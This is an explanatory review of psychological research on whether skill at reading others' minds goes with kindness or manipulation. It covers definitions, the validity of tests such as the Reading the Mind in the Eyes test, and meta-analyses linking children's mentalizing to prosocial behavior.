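# Does skill at reading minds make people kinder or more manipulative? The human evidence and what it implies for AI

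## What mentalizing, empathy, prosociality and manipulation mean

Mentalizing is the ability to work out what other people believe, want, intend or feel. Psychologists, who also call it theory of mind, have studied it since the late 1970s in apes, children, psychiatric patients and ordinary adults. Much of this work is relevant to whether people who are good at it treat others better or worse, and the same question now arises for AI systems that predict what their users think and feel. Suppose Ruth notices that her colleague Tom has stopped joking in meetings, answers emails at midnight and goes quiet whenever somebody mentions the budget. She correctly concludes that he is afraid of losing his job. She also knows that the planned cuts fall on another department. Having recognized his fear, she could reassure him by telling him so. She could also use the same insight to get him to take her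 weekend shifts, by keeping what she knows to herself and remarking that management is watching who is flexible.

### The terms

Researchers acknowledge that they use this field's terms loosely. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked 45 specialists, from neuroscientists to philosophers, what the main terms mean, and no definition won unanimous agreement. Ninety percent accepted a definition of mentalizing close to the one above, though theirs also covers a person's own mental states. Two thirds treated "theory of mind" as a strict synonym for mentalizing. The panel would prefer to reserve that phrase for the everyday psychological knowledge people use when they mentalize, such as the knowledge that minds differ from one person to the next. But decades of experiments use both terms for the same ability.

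Cognitive empathy means understanding another person's mental state, especially an emotion, without necessarily sharing it. Almost every case of it is also mentalizing. When Ruth works out that Tom is afraid, she does both. But mentalizing need not involve emotion, as when she works out that Tom believes the budget meeting is on Thursday. Quesque and colleagues would drop the term "cognitive empathy", and 85% of their panel agreed to say "mentalizing" instead. One reason to keep track of which term a study uses is that the two often go with different measurements. Imuta, Song and colleagues (2022) note in *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates* that bullying researchers have mostly measured empathy with questionnaires and theory of mind with performance tasks, which have right and wrong answers.

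Affective empathy is feeling an emotion in response to somebody else's. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) defines it strictly. Ruth must have a feeling that resembles Tom's, she must have it because she saw or imagined his, and she must know that it started with him. If her stomach tightens as she watches him and she knows the dread is his, that counts. If the whole office is jumpy and she catches the mood without knowing where it came from, Singer calls it emotional contagion, which infants and many animals also show and which requires no mentalizing. Imuta and colleagues use a looser definition, an emotional response that suits the other person's situation. Under that definition, Ruth's pity for Tom would count even if she felt no fear herself, so two studies of "affective empathy" may not be measuring quite the same thing.

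Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, warn against confusing "affective theory of mind" with affective empathy. Affective theory of mind is knowing that Tom is afraid, while affective empathy is feeling some of his fear. A con artist needs to know what a victim feels, but sharing the feeling would get in the way. Singer reports that people's scores on the two kinds of measure show no significant correlation, so someone who is easily moved by others may be a poor judge of what they are thinking.

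Empathic concern, or compassion, is caring about another person's welfare and wanting it to improve. Ruth can be calm and still want Tom to be all right. She can also share his fear and do nothing for him. Singer describes an "empathic distress" in which the other person's suffering becomes one's own burden. People in that state often want to get away, so Ruth might start eating lunch somewhere else. Concern also doesn't require skill at reading minds. A kind but obtuse Ruth might mistake Tom's silence for exhaustion and urge him to take two weeks' leave, which he would hate to hear because he expects to lose his job.

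Whether Ruth's bad advice is prosocial behavior depends on the definition. The usual short definition is voluntary action that benefits another person, but Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, reviewed 273 articles on the subject in four psychology journals and found that only 70 defined their terms. Her advice is prosocial under definitions based on intention, but not under those based on results. A few definitions count whatever the society in question approves of. Pfattheicher and colleagues also give the example of an employee who compliments a superior in the hope of promotion. The compliment is prosocial by intention, because the employee wants the superior to feel good, but it is not altruistic, because the superior's good mood is only a means. Similarly, Ruth might reassure Tom solely because she needs his half of a report by Friday. An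 experiment that counts helpful acts would give her the same score as someone who was worried about him.

Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) is very like Ruth's tactic: the manipulator draws someone's attention to something they fear and then heightens the fear. Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, others that it is a kind of trickery, and others that it is a kind of pressure. Ruth's second plan involves both trickery, because she hides what she knows about the cuts, and pressure. If she threatened to get Tom sacked unless he took the shifts, most people would call that coercion. Manipulation need not be hidden. Tom may see exactly what Ruth is doing and give in anyway, as people do with nagging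 and guilt trips. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) points out that the trickery and pressure accounts each capture only some of the clear cases.

Manipulativeness, by contrast, is a trait, the tendency to steer others by deception or pressure for one's own ends. The American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-IV and DSM-5 Criteria for the Personality Disorders* (2012) describes it as frequent use of subterfuge, charm or ingratiation to control people or get one's way. This definition concerns how often people try to manipulate others, not whether they succeed. A manipulative colleague who wrongly thinks Tom is ambitious and tempts him with a promotion will fail. Researchers also often measure manipulativeness as one part of a broader set of traits. The best-known clinical checklist of psychopathic traits that Song and colleagues describe includes manipulation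 and lying but also callousness, impulsivity and criminal behavior, so a person's total score is only partly about manipulation.

### Ability, habit and motive

Ruth could have had the ability to read Tom's mind but no inclination to use it. Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022), in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, separate differences in how accurately people represent mental states from differences in how inclined they are to do so.

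On their account, a person infers what someone thinks by combining the situation with a judgment about what kind of mind that person has. If a dark bedroom suddenly turns cold, a superstitious person may suspect a ghost, while a skeptic will suspect an open window. A rumor of cuts frightens Tom, who worries about everything, but hardly interests a colleague who has another offer. Ruth can get Tom's thoughts wrong if she misjudges his character, has a poor general sense of which traits go together, or fails to combine his character with the situation. In Long and colleagues' test of 55 young adults, those who more accurately judged the personalities of people in filmed interviews also judged those people's thoughts more accurately.

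She may also be in the habit of not thinking about Tom's mind unless somebody asks her to. Keysers and Gazzola (2014), in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, distinguished the ability to empathize from the propensity to do so, after brain-imaging work on psychopathy. People with psychopathy showed weaker brain responses than others when they just watched someone in pain, and the gap narrowed when the experimenters asked them to empathize. Keysers and Gazzola suggest that propensity, more than ability, may best predict whether people help when helping requires a sacrifice. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, it poses a problem for research, because a test that instructs people to say what a character is thinking gives them a prompt they don't get in daily life.

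The two are distinct enough in principle, but it is less clear how well they can be separated in practice. Pomareda, Devine and Apperly (2024), in *Mindreading quality versus quantity*, showed film clips to 128 psychology students and asked what had happened. They counted the mental-state words in each answer, as a rough index of inclination, and separately graded how well the answer fitted the scene. A statistical model that treated the counts and grades as separate fitted the data acceptably, but so did a model that treated them as one. Neither the counts nor the grades were related to the students' scores on a questionnaire about their motivation to read minds. The two-part model did explain somewhat more, since religious students used more mental-state words but gave answers that fitted the scenes less well. This is modest support for the distinction.

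A person's motive for using the skill is distinct from how readily they use it. Ruth may study people closely because she is fond of them, because she likes gossip or because she likes to win, and we can't tell which from how well she reads Tom. Empathic concern is one such motive, and self-interest is another. Motive can affect how often someone uses the skill, though. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous traits, discusses an earlier suggestion that adults with psychopathy may take another person's perspective only when it helps them reach a goal, which would spare them from registering the harm they do.

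### Three hypotheses

The most hopeful view is that skill at reading minds makes people more caring. Once Ruth sees that Tom is frightened, his fear is harder to ignore, and she is less likely to hurt him unknowingly. Imuta and colleagues recount that early researchers often assumed school bullies read minds badly and so did not grasp how their actions affected others psychologically.

In 1999, Jon Sutton and colleagues introduced the opposite view to that literature, proposing that some bullies are unusually good at reading minds and use the skill to control their victims. On this view, the skill promotes exploitation because it helps people notice opportunities for it. If Ruth had never noticed Tom's fear, she could not have thought of using it.

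A third view is that skill at reading minds is a neutral tool that makes people better at whatever they already want to do. *Mind Reading Skills and Empathy* (Lonigro, Laghi and colleagues, 2014), a study of 197 schoolchildren, uses the terms "nice" and "nasty" theory of mind for behavior that applies this ability to prosocial or antisocial ends.

The hypotheses predict different correlations (measures of how closely two variables vary together) and different results when experimenters train the skill.

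| Hypothesis | Skill and helping | Skill and manipulativeness | Training the skill alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill promotes care | Positive correlation | Negative correlation | People help more and exploit less |
| Skill promotes exploitation | Zero or negative | Positive | People deceive and pressure others more |
| Skill is a neutral tool | Positive among people who care, near zero among those who do not | Near zero, though skilled manipulators succeed more often | No uniform change; people get better at pursuing the aims they had |

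The predictions overlap more than they appear to in the table. If skill is a neutral tool and most people in a sample wish their colleagues well, skill will make most of them more helpful. The whole sample will then show a small positive correlation between skill and helping, as the care hypothesis also predicts. To tell the two hypotheses apart, researchers have to measure motive as well as skill and check whether the correlation weakens among people with little concern for others, which few designs do.

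Correlations also don't establish what causes what. Sutton's group suggested that bullies might get better at mind reading by bullying. Kind children might likewise learn about minds from having more friends. A third factor, such as good language ability, might also both raise test scores and improve behavior. A training experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning people to a course in mentalizing or to some other activity. If those who took the course then help more, the course caused the difference. But if the course also taught kindness, it would be unclear whether that or the mentalizing training had the effect.

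### Correlation and meta-analysis

Psychologists write a correlation as *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose researchers give 200 people a mentalizing test and count each person's helpful acts for a month. *r* would be 1 if every extra point on the test went with the same number of extra helpful acts, and −1 if every extra point went with the same drop in helpful acts. An *r* of 0 means there is no linear link, which can mean that skill makes no difference or that opposite trends in two groups cancel out.

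Correlations in this field tend to be small. With *r* = .19, two measures share about 3.6% of their variance (.19 squared), where variance is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The same correlation looks larger in the binomial effect size display, proposed by Rosenthal and Rubin (1982), which adds half of *r* to 50% for one group and subtracts it for the other. Their example was psychotherapy, where an average *r* of .32 accounts for "only 10% of the variance" but corresponds to a rise in the success rate from 34% to 66%. For *r* = .19, the display implies that about 60 of 100 people in the upper half on the mentalizing test would be above the median for helping (the midpoint that half the sample exceeds), compared with about 40 of 100 in the lower half.

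The display slightly exaggerates the effect. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and we divide the sample at the median, the split is closer to 56 against 44. We can infer very little from a correlation of this size about what Ruth will do on Monday, but rather more about a company with ten thousand employees. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* calls squaring correlations misleading and argues that even a reliably estimated *r* of .05, though very small for any single event, can matter as events accumulate.

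Single studies are often too small to estimate such numbers well, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis. Song and colleagues' review is typical. They searched three databases with fixed keywords and kept the studies that used an established measure of psychopathic traits and a performance task for theory of mind. That left 42 studies with 7,463 participants, from which they took 142 effect sizes. They averaged these with a random-effects model, which gives more precise estimates more weight and allows the true correlation to differ between studies. They also checked whether the result depended on factors such as the participants' age or the type of task. Imuta and colleagues' meta-analysis was larger, covering 128 studies and 187,454 children and adolescents.

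An average over that many people is less affected by chance than the result of any one study, but if most of the studies share a fault, such as a poor test, the average has it too. Song and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed articles in English. Studies that find no correlation are less likely to be published, so a correlation pooled from published work can be larger than the true one.

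## How mentalizing is tested, and why self-ratings differ from test scores

Psychologists measure mentalizing either by giving people problems with right and wrong answers or by asking them to describe themselves. The two kinds of score barely correlate, so callous people can look good or bad at reading minds depending on which method a researcher chose.

### The performance tasks

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983. In the best-known version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll, Ann, moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, although the child knows that the marble is in the box. Most children start to get this right between the ages of three and five. In a second-order version, Sally secretly watches through the keyhole, and the child has to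 say where Ann expects Sally to look. Sally will go to the box, but Ann expects her to go to the basket because she doesn't know that Sally saw her move the marble. Children get better at this kind of question at about five or six.

In Francesca Happé's Strange Stories (1994), people say things for reasons a listener has to work out. In one, an army captures an enemy soldier and demands to know where his side's tanks are. He knows his captors expect him to lie, so he truthfully tells them that the tanks are in the mountains. Participants explain why he said it. *Social Mind and Long-Lasting Disease*, a study of theory of mind in multiple sclerosis, gave two points for a correct explanation in terms of mental states, one for a merely factual answer and none for an incoherent one. Control stories about physical events show whether someone failed to follow the text.

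In a faux pas story, somebody says something hurtful without realizing it. For example, a woman has just hung new curtains, and a visiting friend calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. Participants say whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, and whether the friend knew that the curtains were new. A participant who thinks the friend was being spiteful has understood that the remark was hurtful but missed that the friend didn't know the curtains were new.

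Simon Baron-Cohen's group at Cambridge published the current form of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test in 2001. Participants look at 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words, such as "arrogant", "confused", "upset" or "relaxed", best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Someone guessing would get about nine right.

The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition, or MASC, comes closest to ordinary life. Participants watch a 15-minute film of four people socializing and answer 45 multiple-choice questions such as "What is Betty feeling?" (Oakley, Brewer and colleagues, 2016, *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion*). Some wrong answers read too much into a character's mind (overmentalizing) and others read too little (undermentalizing). In a made-up example, Tom keeps checking his phone while Ruth talks, and the right answer is that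 he is dreading a message from his boss. "He wants to humiliate her" would be overmentalizing, and "he wants to know the time" would be undermentalizing. A suspicious person and an inattentive one can therefore get the same total score by making opposite mistakes, and they will look equally skilled in a study that reports only totals.

### Does the Eyes test measure mentalizing?

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, proposed two criteria for a true mentalizing task. Passing it must require people to represent a mental state, and to keep the other person's mental state separate from their own. The Sally task meets both, since a child who confuses Sally's view with their own will point to the box. Quesque and Rossetti concluded that most classic tests do not require people to represent another person's mental state.

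Song and colleagues applied both criteria to the tasks in their meta-analysis. False-belief tasks, faux pas stories, the story tasks and the MASC met both, while the Eyes test met neither. Its critics argue that people can match a face to a word by recognizing and categorizing what they see. Participants also know nothing about the person's situation, so they have no view of their own that could interfere.

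If critics of the Eyes test are right, the problem affects much research. *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2023) reviewed 273 studies of adults, 149 of which used the test. *The 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test' may be less robust than we thought* (Young, 2025) reports that the test exists in at least 39 languages and that the US National Institute of Mental Health endorses it as a "current best option".

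Oakley and colleagues tested whether the Eyes test measures emotion recognition rather than mentalizing. They gave the Eyes test and the MASC to 19 autistic adults and 23 non-autistic adults with similar levels of alexithymia, which is difficulty in recognizing one's own emotions. Autistic people tend to do badly on mentalizing tasks, and people with alexithymia tend to do badly at naming emotions in faces. The autistic and non-autistic groups scored almost the same on the Eyes test, 26.3 and 26.7 out of 36. But when the researchers regrouped everyone by alexithymia, those with severe alexithymia scored 24.7 and the rest 27.4. On the MASC, autistic participants scored 31.2 out of 45 and non-autistic participants 35.7, while alexithymia made no significant difference.

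This is suggestive, but only 14 participants had severe alexithymia. The MASC result was also less clear when the researchers used questionnaire scores for autistic traits instead of diagnoses. Those scores predicted performance only after they excluded the questions about feelings. In a later exchange, *No evidence for an opposite pattern of cognitive performance in autistic individuals* (Oakley, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) reported that another team had confirmed the link between alexithymia and low Eyes scores, though the two teams still disagreed about the mentalizing results.

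Oakley and colleagues distinguish recognizing emotions from mentalizing because some patients have trouble with only one of them. They acknowledge the objection that an emotion is a mental state, so recognizing one is already a form of mentalizing. Young people with conduct disorder, especially callous ones, tend to do badly on the Eyes test but about average on other mentalizing tasks. Some people with dementia show the opposite pattern. On this evidence, a researcher who gave callous teenagers only the Eyes test could easily mistake trouble reading faces for trouble understanding other people.

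Eyes scores may also reflect vocabulary. Someone who doesn't know what "aghast" means can choose it only by luck or elimination. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites evidence that Eyes scores are strongly related to vocabulary and only moderately to emotion perception. Some researchers now let participants call up a definition of each word. Lim, Brewer and colleagues (2023), in *Response format changes the reading the mind in the eyes test performance*, removed the four options and had people describe the eyes in their own words. Autistic and non-autistic adults both did worse without the options, so the list evidently gives some help.

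The test also has reliability problems. If its 36 items measure one ability, people who do well on some should do well on the others. Psychologists summarize this agreement in a coefficient that normally runs from 0 to 1, and they usually want at least .70. *Sources of individual variability* reports that published coefficients for the Eyes test range from .17 to .96, with 58% below .70. *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test shows poor psychometric properties* (Higgins, Ross and colleagues, 2022) reports similarly poor results from a large sample that matched the US population. In The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, critics who had reviewed the literature called for researchers to abandon the test.

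Murphy and Hall (2024) defended the test, objecting that the reviewers had confused poor reporting with poor validity, and had paid too much attention to how well the items correlate with each other and too little to what the scores predict. The reviewers replied in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2024) that most findings from the test still lack support and can't be interpreted. Murphy and Hall's first objection is fair, because a study that reports no reliability figure may still have used a reliable test, but readers can't tell whether it did. It is safest to treat an Eyes score as a measure of how well someone puts words to facial expressions. That ability is relevant to both kindness and manipulation, but Ruth would need more than that to work out that Tom is mistaken about the cuts.

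### Questionnaires

The questionnaires are quicker and cheaper. In the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which Mark Davis published in 1980, people rate how well 28 statements describe them. Its four scales are perspective taking, empathic concern, fantasy (getting absorbed in fictional characters) and personal distress (becoming upset in other people's emergencies). One perspective-taking item is about the habit of trying to look at everybody's side of a disagreement before deciding. A person can have this habit and still be bad at understanding the other sides.

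The Basic Empathy Scale has separate cognitive and affective parts. One of the nine cognitive items, reproduced in *The Use of "Literary Fiction" to Promote Mentalizing Ability*, is "When someone is feeling down I can usually understand how they feel". Respondents agree or disagree on a five-point scale, so their answers show how they judge their own ability. The Empathy Quotient, which Baron-Cohen and Sally Wheelwright published in 2004, combines skill and feeling in one total, so an item about noticing that someone is hiding an emotion counts alongside one about enjoying caring for people. *Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, a systematic review, warns that researchers have used empathy questionnaires to characterize vulnerable groups before sufficiently validating the questionnaires.

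Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants to see whether people who rate themselves as good at understanding others do well on tests of that ability. Self-ratings accounted for about 1% of the variance in test scores, a correlation of about .10. If we split people at the median on both measures, about 53 of every 100 in the upper half on the questionnaire would also be in the upper half on the test, compared with 50 by chance. Ratings of affective empathy predicted test scores about as well as ratings of cognitive empathy did, which would be surprising if the cognitive ratings measured a cognitive skill. The results were similar for children and adults, and for ordinary and clinical or forensic samples.

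The average correlation may be weak because pooling hides stronger links between particular scales and particular tasks. Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition*, tested this in three studies with 2,376 participants. They separated perspective taking from the tendency to catch other people's emotions, and simple emotion recognition from harder inferences about thoughts, but still found little association between self-ratings and task performance. How easily people understood their own emotions predicted performance better than either kind of self-rated empathy. An earlier set of studies, which they cite, found a correlation of .20 between perspective-taking ratings and four tasks, so the link may be slightly stronger than the average implies.

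Random error in the test scores or the self-ratings weakens the correlation between them, but this can't explain much of the mismatch. If the tests had a reliability of .60 and the questionnaires .80, correcting for the error would raise a correlation of .10 only to about .14. A likelier reason is that people have little evidence of how well they read others. They seldom find out that they have misread somebody, so when they fill in a questionnaire they rely more on a general picture of themselves than on a record of when they were right or wrong.

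Self-ratings also depend on how much a person cares about other people's views. Suppose Ruth's manager, Carla, can tell within a minute who in a meeting is nervous, and uses this when she negotiates pay. She doesn't care how disagreements look to other people. If she answers the Interpersonal Reactivity Index honestly, she will score low on perspective taking, and a researcher may report that she lacks cognitive empathy. Yet she might score near the top on a performance task. So when a study finds that callous people score low on such a questionnaire, the reason may be a lack of interest rather than skill. Self-ratings can also be too high, since a prisoner who hopes for parole has good reason to describe himself as understanding. Skill is harder to fake on a performance task, though a bored participant can still do badly.

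### Shared raters, easy tests and clever participants

Questionnaires create another problem when the same person rates both social understanding and behavior. People who think of themselves as nice will probably rate themselves as both perceptive and helpful, so the two ratings will correlate even if these people are neither. The same can happen when a teacher rates a child's social understanding and then the child's behavior. This shared-rater bias can make social understanding look more closely tied to kindness than it is. Overlapping questions add to the problem. Most measures of psychopathic traits include lack of empathy, so their correlation with an empathy questionnaire comes partly from asking about the same thing twice.

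Performance tasks avoid much of this, but many are too easy for adults. Yeung and colleagues found 75 tasks in use, of which only about a third were designed to detect differences between individuals. Most of the others were designed to compare groups, such as people with and without schizophrenia. Among the tasks with usable figures, about half had an average score above 85% on at least one part. When nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, which psychologists call a ceiling effect, the test can't separate good mind readers from excellent ones, and its correlation with anything else will shrink toward zero.

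| Task | Average adult score | Meets both criteria |
|---|---|---|
| First-order false belief | 91% | Yes |
| Second-order false belief | 73% | Yes |
| Strange Stories | 87% | Yes |
| Faux pas stories | 86% | Yes |
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes | 72% | No |
| MASC | 74% | Yes |

The Eyes test is popular partly because adults' scores don't cluster at the maximum. The MASC looks like the better choice, since it also leaves room for differences in scores and meets both criteria, but only 11 of the 273 studies used it. Yeung and colleagues found no evidence on whether MASC scores predict how people get on socially. Researchers use tests like these to explain cruelty and kindness, but support for the eight most popular tasks together is thin. Nine studies had examined whether scores on them predict how people get on socially, and only four gave clearly positive results.

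Scores on these tests may also reflect language skill and general intelligence. To explain the captured soldier's answer, a participant has to follow a paragraph, hold several facts in mind and put a motive into words. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, discusses evidence that such tasks may partly measure general cognitive ability. If prisoners have had less schooling than the comparison group, they may score lower for that reason alone, and the gap will look like a deficit in understanding others. Researchers can measure verbal ability and adjust for it statistically, but this may also remove real differences in mentalizing skill, because children learn about minds largely by talking.

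### A checklist for reading a study

- Did participants take a test or rate themselves? Self-ratings are poor evidence about skill, whatever the scale is called.
- If they took a test, could they have passed it without working out what somebody thought? With the Eyes test, read "recognizes expressions" wherever the paper has "theory of mind".
- Who rated the kindness or manipulativeness? Be wary if the same person also rated the skill.
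- What was the average score? If it was above about 85%, a correlation near zero tells you very little.
- Did the researchers measure verbal ability and intelligence, and does the result survive when they adjust for them?
- If the task distinguishes kinds of error, did low scorers read too little into people or too much?

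## Mentalizing and helping in children

Children who are better at reading minds tend to be slightly more helpful. In *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, Imuta, Henry and colleagues (2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12 and found an average correlation of .19 between mentalizing scores and prosocial behavior.

The link was about equally strong in boys and girls, and for helping, cooperating and comforting. Its strength also depended little on whether the tests concerned thoughts or emotions, or whether they involved false beliefs. The link was slightly stronger in children aged six and over.

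Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of mind, empathy, and prosocial behavior in children and adolescent*, found a correlation of .24 in 24 studies with 16,265 participants. The margin of error runs from .18 to .31, so the difference from the earlier review's .19 may be chance. But the samples also differ, because Qiu and colleagues included people up to age 19 and took more than half of their correlations from adolescents. Their average study had nearly 700 participants, compared with about 85 in the earlier review. About two thirds of their correlations used self-ratings of mentalizing, such as the perspective-taking scale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. Those correlations averaged .28, while those from performance tasks averaged .20, close to the earlier .19. Since self-ratings are poor evidence of skill, .20 is the better estimate.

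In a second analysis, of 29 studies with 23,304 participants, Qiu and colleagues found that empathy correlated .36 with prosocial behavior. The figures depend heavily on who rated the behavior, so they don't establish that feeling matters more than understanding.

| Who rated the prosocial behavior | Correlation with mentalizing | Correlation with empathy |
|---|---|---|
| The young people themselves | .28 | .40 |
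| Parents | .12 (not significant) | .27 |
| Teachers | .17 | .07 (not significant) |

Most of the empathy correlations come from young people who rated their own behavior. If they also rated their own empathy, as is usual in such research, shared-rater bias may account for much of the .40 correlation. Qiu and colleagues instead blame the teachers' ratings, because teachers see only some of what a child does and may have favorites. Only three studies of empathy used teachers' ratings, which is too few to dismiss empathy. Still, we can't infer from the correlations of .36 and .24 that empathy matters more than mentalizing.

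### How understanding could lead to helping

Brazzelli, Pepe and Grazzani (2022) point out in *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* that to help someone, a child must recognize that the person has a problem and understand how to solve it. Suppose six-year-old Maya sees a classmate, Leo, standing at the edge of a game. He might want to join in or be happy watching. If he is shy, shouting an invitation across the playground could embarrass him, and it would be kinder to walk over and ask him quietly.

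There is some evidence that mentalizing makes children more attentive to needs like Leo's. *Theory of mind and emotion understanding predict moral development in early childhood* followed 128 children from age three and a half to five and a half, then gave them stories in which one character's needs conflicted with another's. Children with more advanced mentalizing referred more to psychological needs when they reasoned about what to do. Better emotion understanding predicted more references to physical and material needs.

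Mentalizing could also give Maya a reason to help, because she may foresee how grateful Leo will be or how guilty she will feel if she leaves him there. Malti et al. (2016) discuss sympathy, guilt about failing to help and moral reasoning as motives in middle childhood, and suggest that guilt may make up for weak sympathy. In *Sharing and Allocation in Preschool Children*, children who anticipated negative emotions shared more, and mentalizing influenced sharing only indirectly, through how children rated the feelings that followed from a decision.

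Qiu and colleagues regard mentalizing as a neutral tool that lets a child work out what somebody needs, while the motivation to help comes from empathy. Their results can't test this view, because they analyzed mentalizing and empathy separately.

### Helping that needs little mentalizing

Much helping starts too early to depend on an understanding of false beliefs. Brazzelli and colleagues describe infants who begin to help between 8 and 11 months, and who by their first birthday will pick up things an adult can't reach. Toddlers share food and toys at around 18 to 24 months if the other person makes it clear they want them, and comfort people from about two. Most children don't pass the Sally task until at least a year later.

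Such helping still involves some understanding of minds, because a baby who hands over a dropped pen has grasped that the adult wants it. *A construct divided* argues that helping, sharing and comforting make different demands on social understanding. False beliefs become important when they lead someone to do something that won't get them what they want. If Sally is struggling to open the basket because she thinks her marble is inside, a child who realizes she is mistaken will bring her the box with the marble in it, while a child who doesn't will help her open the basket.

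Brazzelli and colleagues tested 127 Italian toddlers aged two to three. An experimenter dropped a toy out of reach, held out an empty container while the child had a full one, or pretended to hurt her knee. She never asked for help. Emotion knowledge, mentalizing and language each explained some of the differences in how the toddlers responded. So mentalizing may be useful even when children could help with very little of it. Older children may also help for reasons that require no mentalizing, such as a rule about taking turns.

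### Does mentalizing come first?

Researchers can partly check whether mentalizing or helpfulness comes first by following the same children for several years. *Longitudinal effects of theory of mind on later peer relations* (2012) tested 70 children at five, six and seven. Those with better early mentalizing were later more accepted and less rejected by their classmates, and the study attributed this to improvements in their prosocial behavior.

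*False-Belief Understanding and Language Ability Mediate the Relationship between Emotion Comprehension* cites a study of three- to six-year-olds, which began with 210 children. Mentalizing and emotion understanding both predicted parents' ratings of how prosocial their children were. Mentalizing at four and a half predicted the ratings at six, but mentalizing at six was unrelated to the ratings at that age. The tests may have been too easy for six-year-olds, since it is otherwise hard to see why mentalizing would predict later behavior but not current behavior.

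The best evidence comes from *Gender-differentiated effects of theory of mind, emotion understanding, and social preference* (2017), because its researchers watched 114 children in groups of three instead of relying on ratings. Mentalizing at five predicted prosocial behavior at seven, even after they adjusted for age, gender, verbal ability and prosocial behavior at five. Language therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole link, though it does matter in its own right. Brazzelli and colleagues cite a British study of 14,004 children in which those who expressed themselves better at three were more prosocial by five.

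Parenting is harder to rule out. *What enhances the development of emotion understanding in young children?* found that, among 974 children in Norway, emotion understanding grew more between ages four and six if parents were more accurate about what was in their child's mind. Toddlers also tend to be more helpful if their parents talk more about thoughts and feelings when sharing a storybook, according to research cited in *Encouraging children to mentalise about a perceived outgroup increases prosocial behaviour* (McLoughlin and Over, 2019). The same parenting could therefore improve both mind reading and helping. Adjusting for children's behavior at five removes whatever effect parents have had by then, but not the effect of what they do over the next two years.

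The Norwegian researchers also found that children with better social skills at four later gained more emotion understanding, so the influence probably runs in both directions. Better mentalizing also does not always win friends through kindness. In *Theory of Mind and Sociometric Peer Status*, Lonigro, Baiocco and colleagues (2018) studied 177 children aged 8 to 11 and found that only disruptive and aggressive behavior, not prosocial behavior, accounted for any link between mentalizing and standing among classmates.

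### Samples with no link or a negative one

In *The Curious Relation between Theory of Mind and Sharing*, Cowell, Samek and colleagues (2015) gave the Sally task to 98 preschoolers from the Chicago area. Each child then got six stickers and, while the experimenter looked away, could put some in a bag for a child who wouldn't get to play. Children who passed the task gave away 1.59 stickers on average, and those who failed gave 2.8. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age. They suggest that children who can take another person's view may also realize that they can keep the stickers without consequences.

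The result is striking but weakly supported. The children gave 2.54 stickers on average, which implies that only about one in five passed, so the lower average comes from roughly 20 children. They also took only one false-belief test, which a child can pass by guessing. Vuylsteke repeated the design in a student thesis with 109 Dutch children and found no link. *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity* (Schug, Takagishi and colleagues, 2016) found that preschoolers who passed were more generous than the others. Those children had just played a bargaining game face to face with another child, so they had more reason to think about how their partner would react.

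Hao and Liu (2016), in *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, reported a positive link between mentalizing and helping in children and a negative one in adolescents. They read five of Happé's Strange Stories to people in Beijing, then asked for help with up to ten questions from a survey that someone else was supposed to answer. Among the 48 children, aged 8 to 10, total mentalizing scores correlated .17 with whether they helped and .20 with how many questions they took on. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the positive link reported in children comes from two of the five stories.

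Among the 45 adolescents, aged 13 to 15, the figures were −.26 and −.38. Only the second was clearly significant, and with so few people its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −.1 to −.6. The stories about white lies and irony accounted for most of the effect. Perhaps teenagers who understood polite lies were also better at recognizing a request they could refuse.

Other studies of adolescents suggest the opposite. Qiu and colleagues found an average correlation of .26 for that age group, though many of the correlations they averaged came from self-ratings. *Kindness Is the Language That the Deaf Can Hear* found no significant link between mentalizing and kindness in early adolescence, but correlations of .21 in middle adolescence and .50 in late adolescence. Hao and Liu's result may hold for that request and that group, but it is weak evidence that teenagers in general use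 the skill against other people.

Findings about gender are just as inconsistent. Rix, Monks and O'Toole (2023), in *Theory of Mind and Young Children's Behaviour*, tested 193 English children aged four to seven and had school staff rate their behavior. Mentalizing correlated .27 with prosocial behavior in girls but not significantly in boys. Rix and colleagues cite one earlier study that also found the link only in girls and another that found it only in boys. The correlation for the whole sample was .19, so the boys' figure was probably around .1. With fewer than a hundred children of each gender, a gap that size could easily arise by chance. When Rix and colleagues also took account of aggression, solitude and victimization, mentalizing no longer significantly predicted prosocial behavior in either gender.

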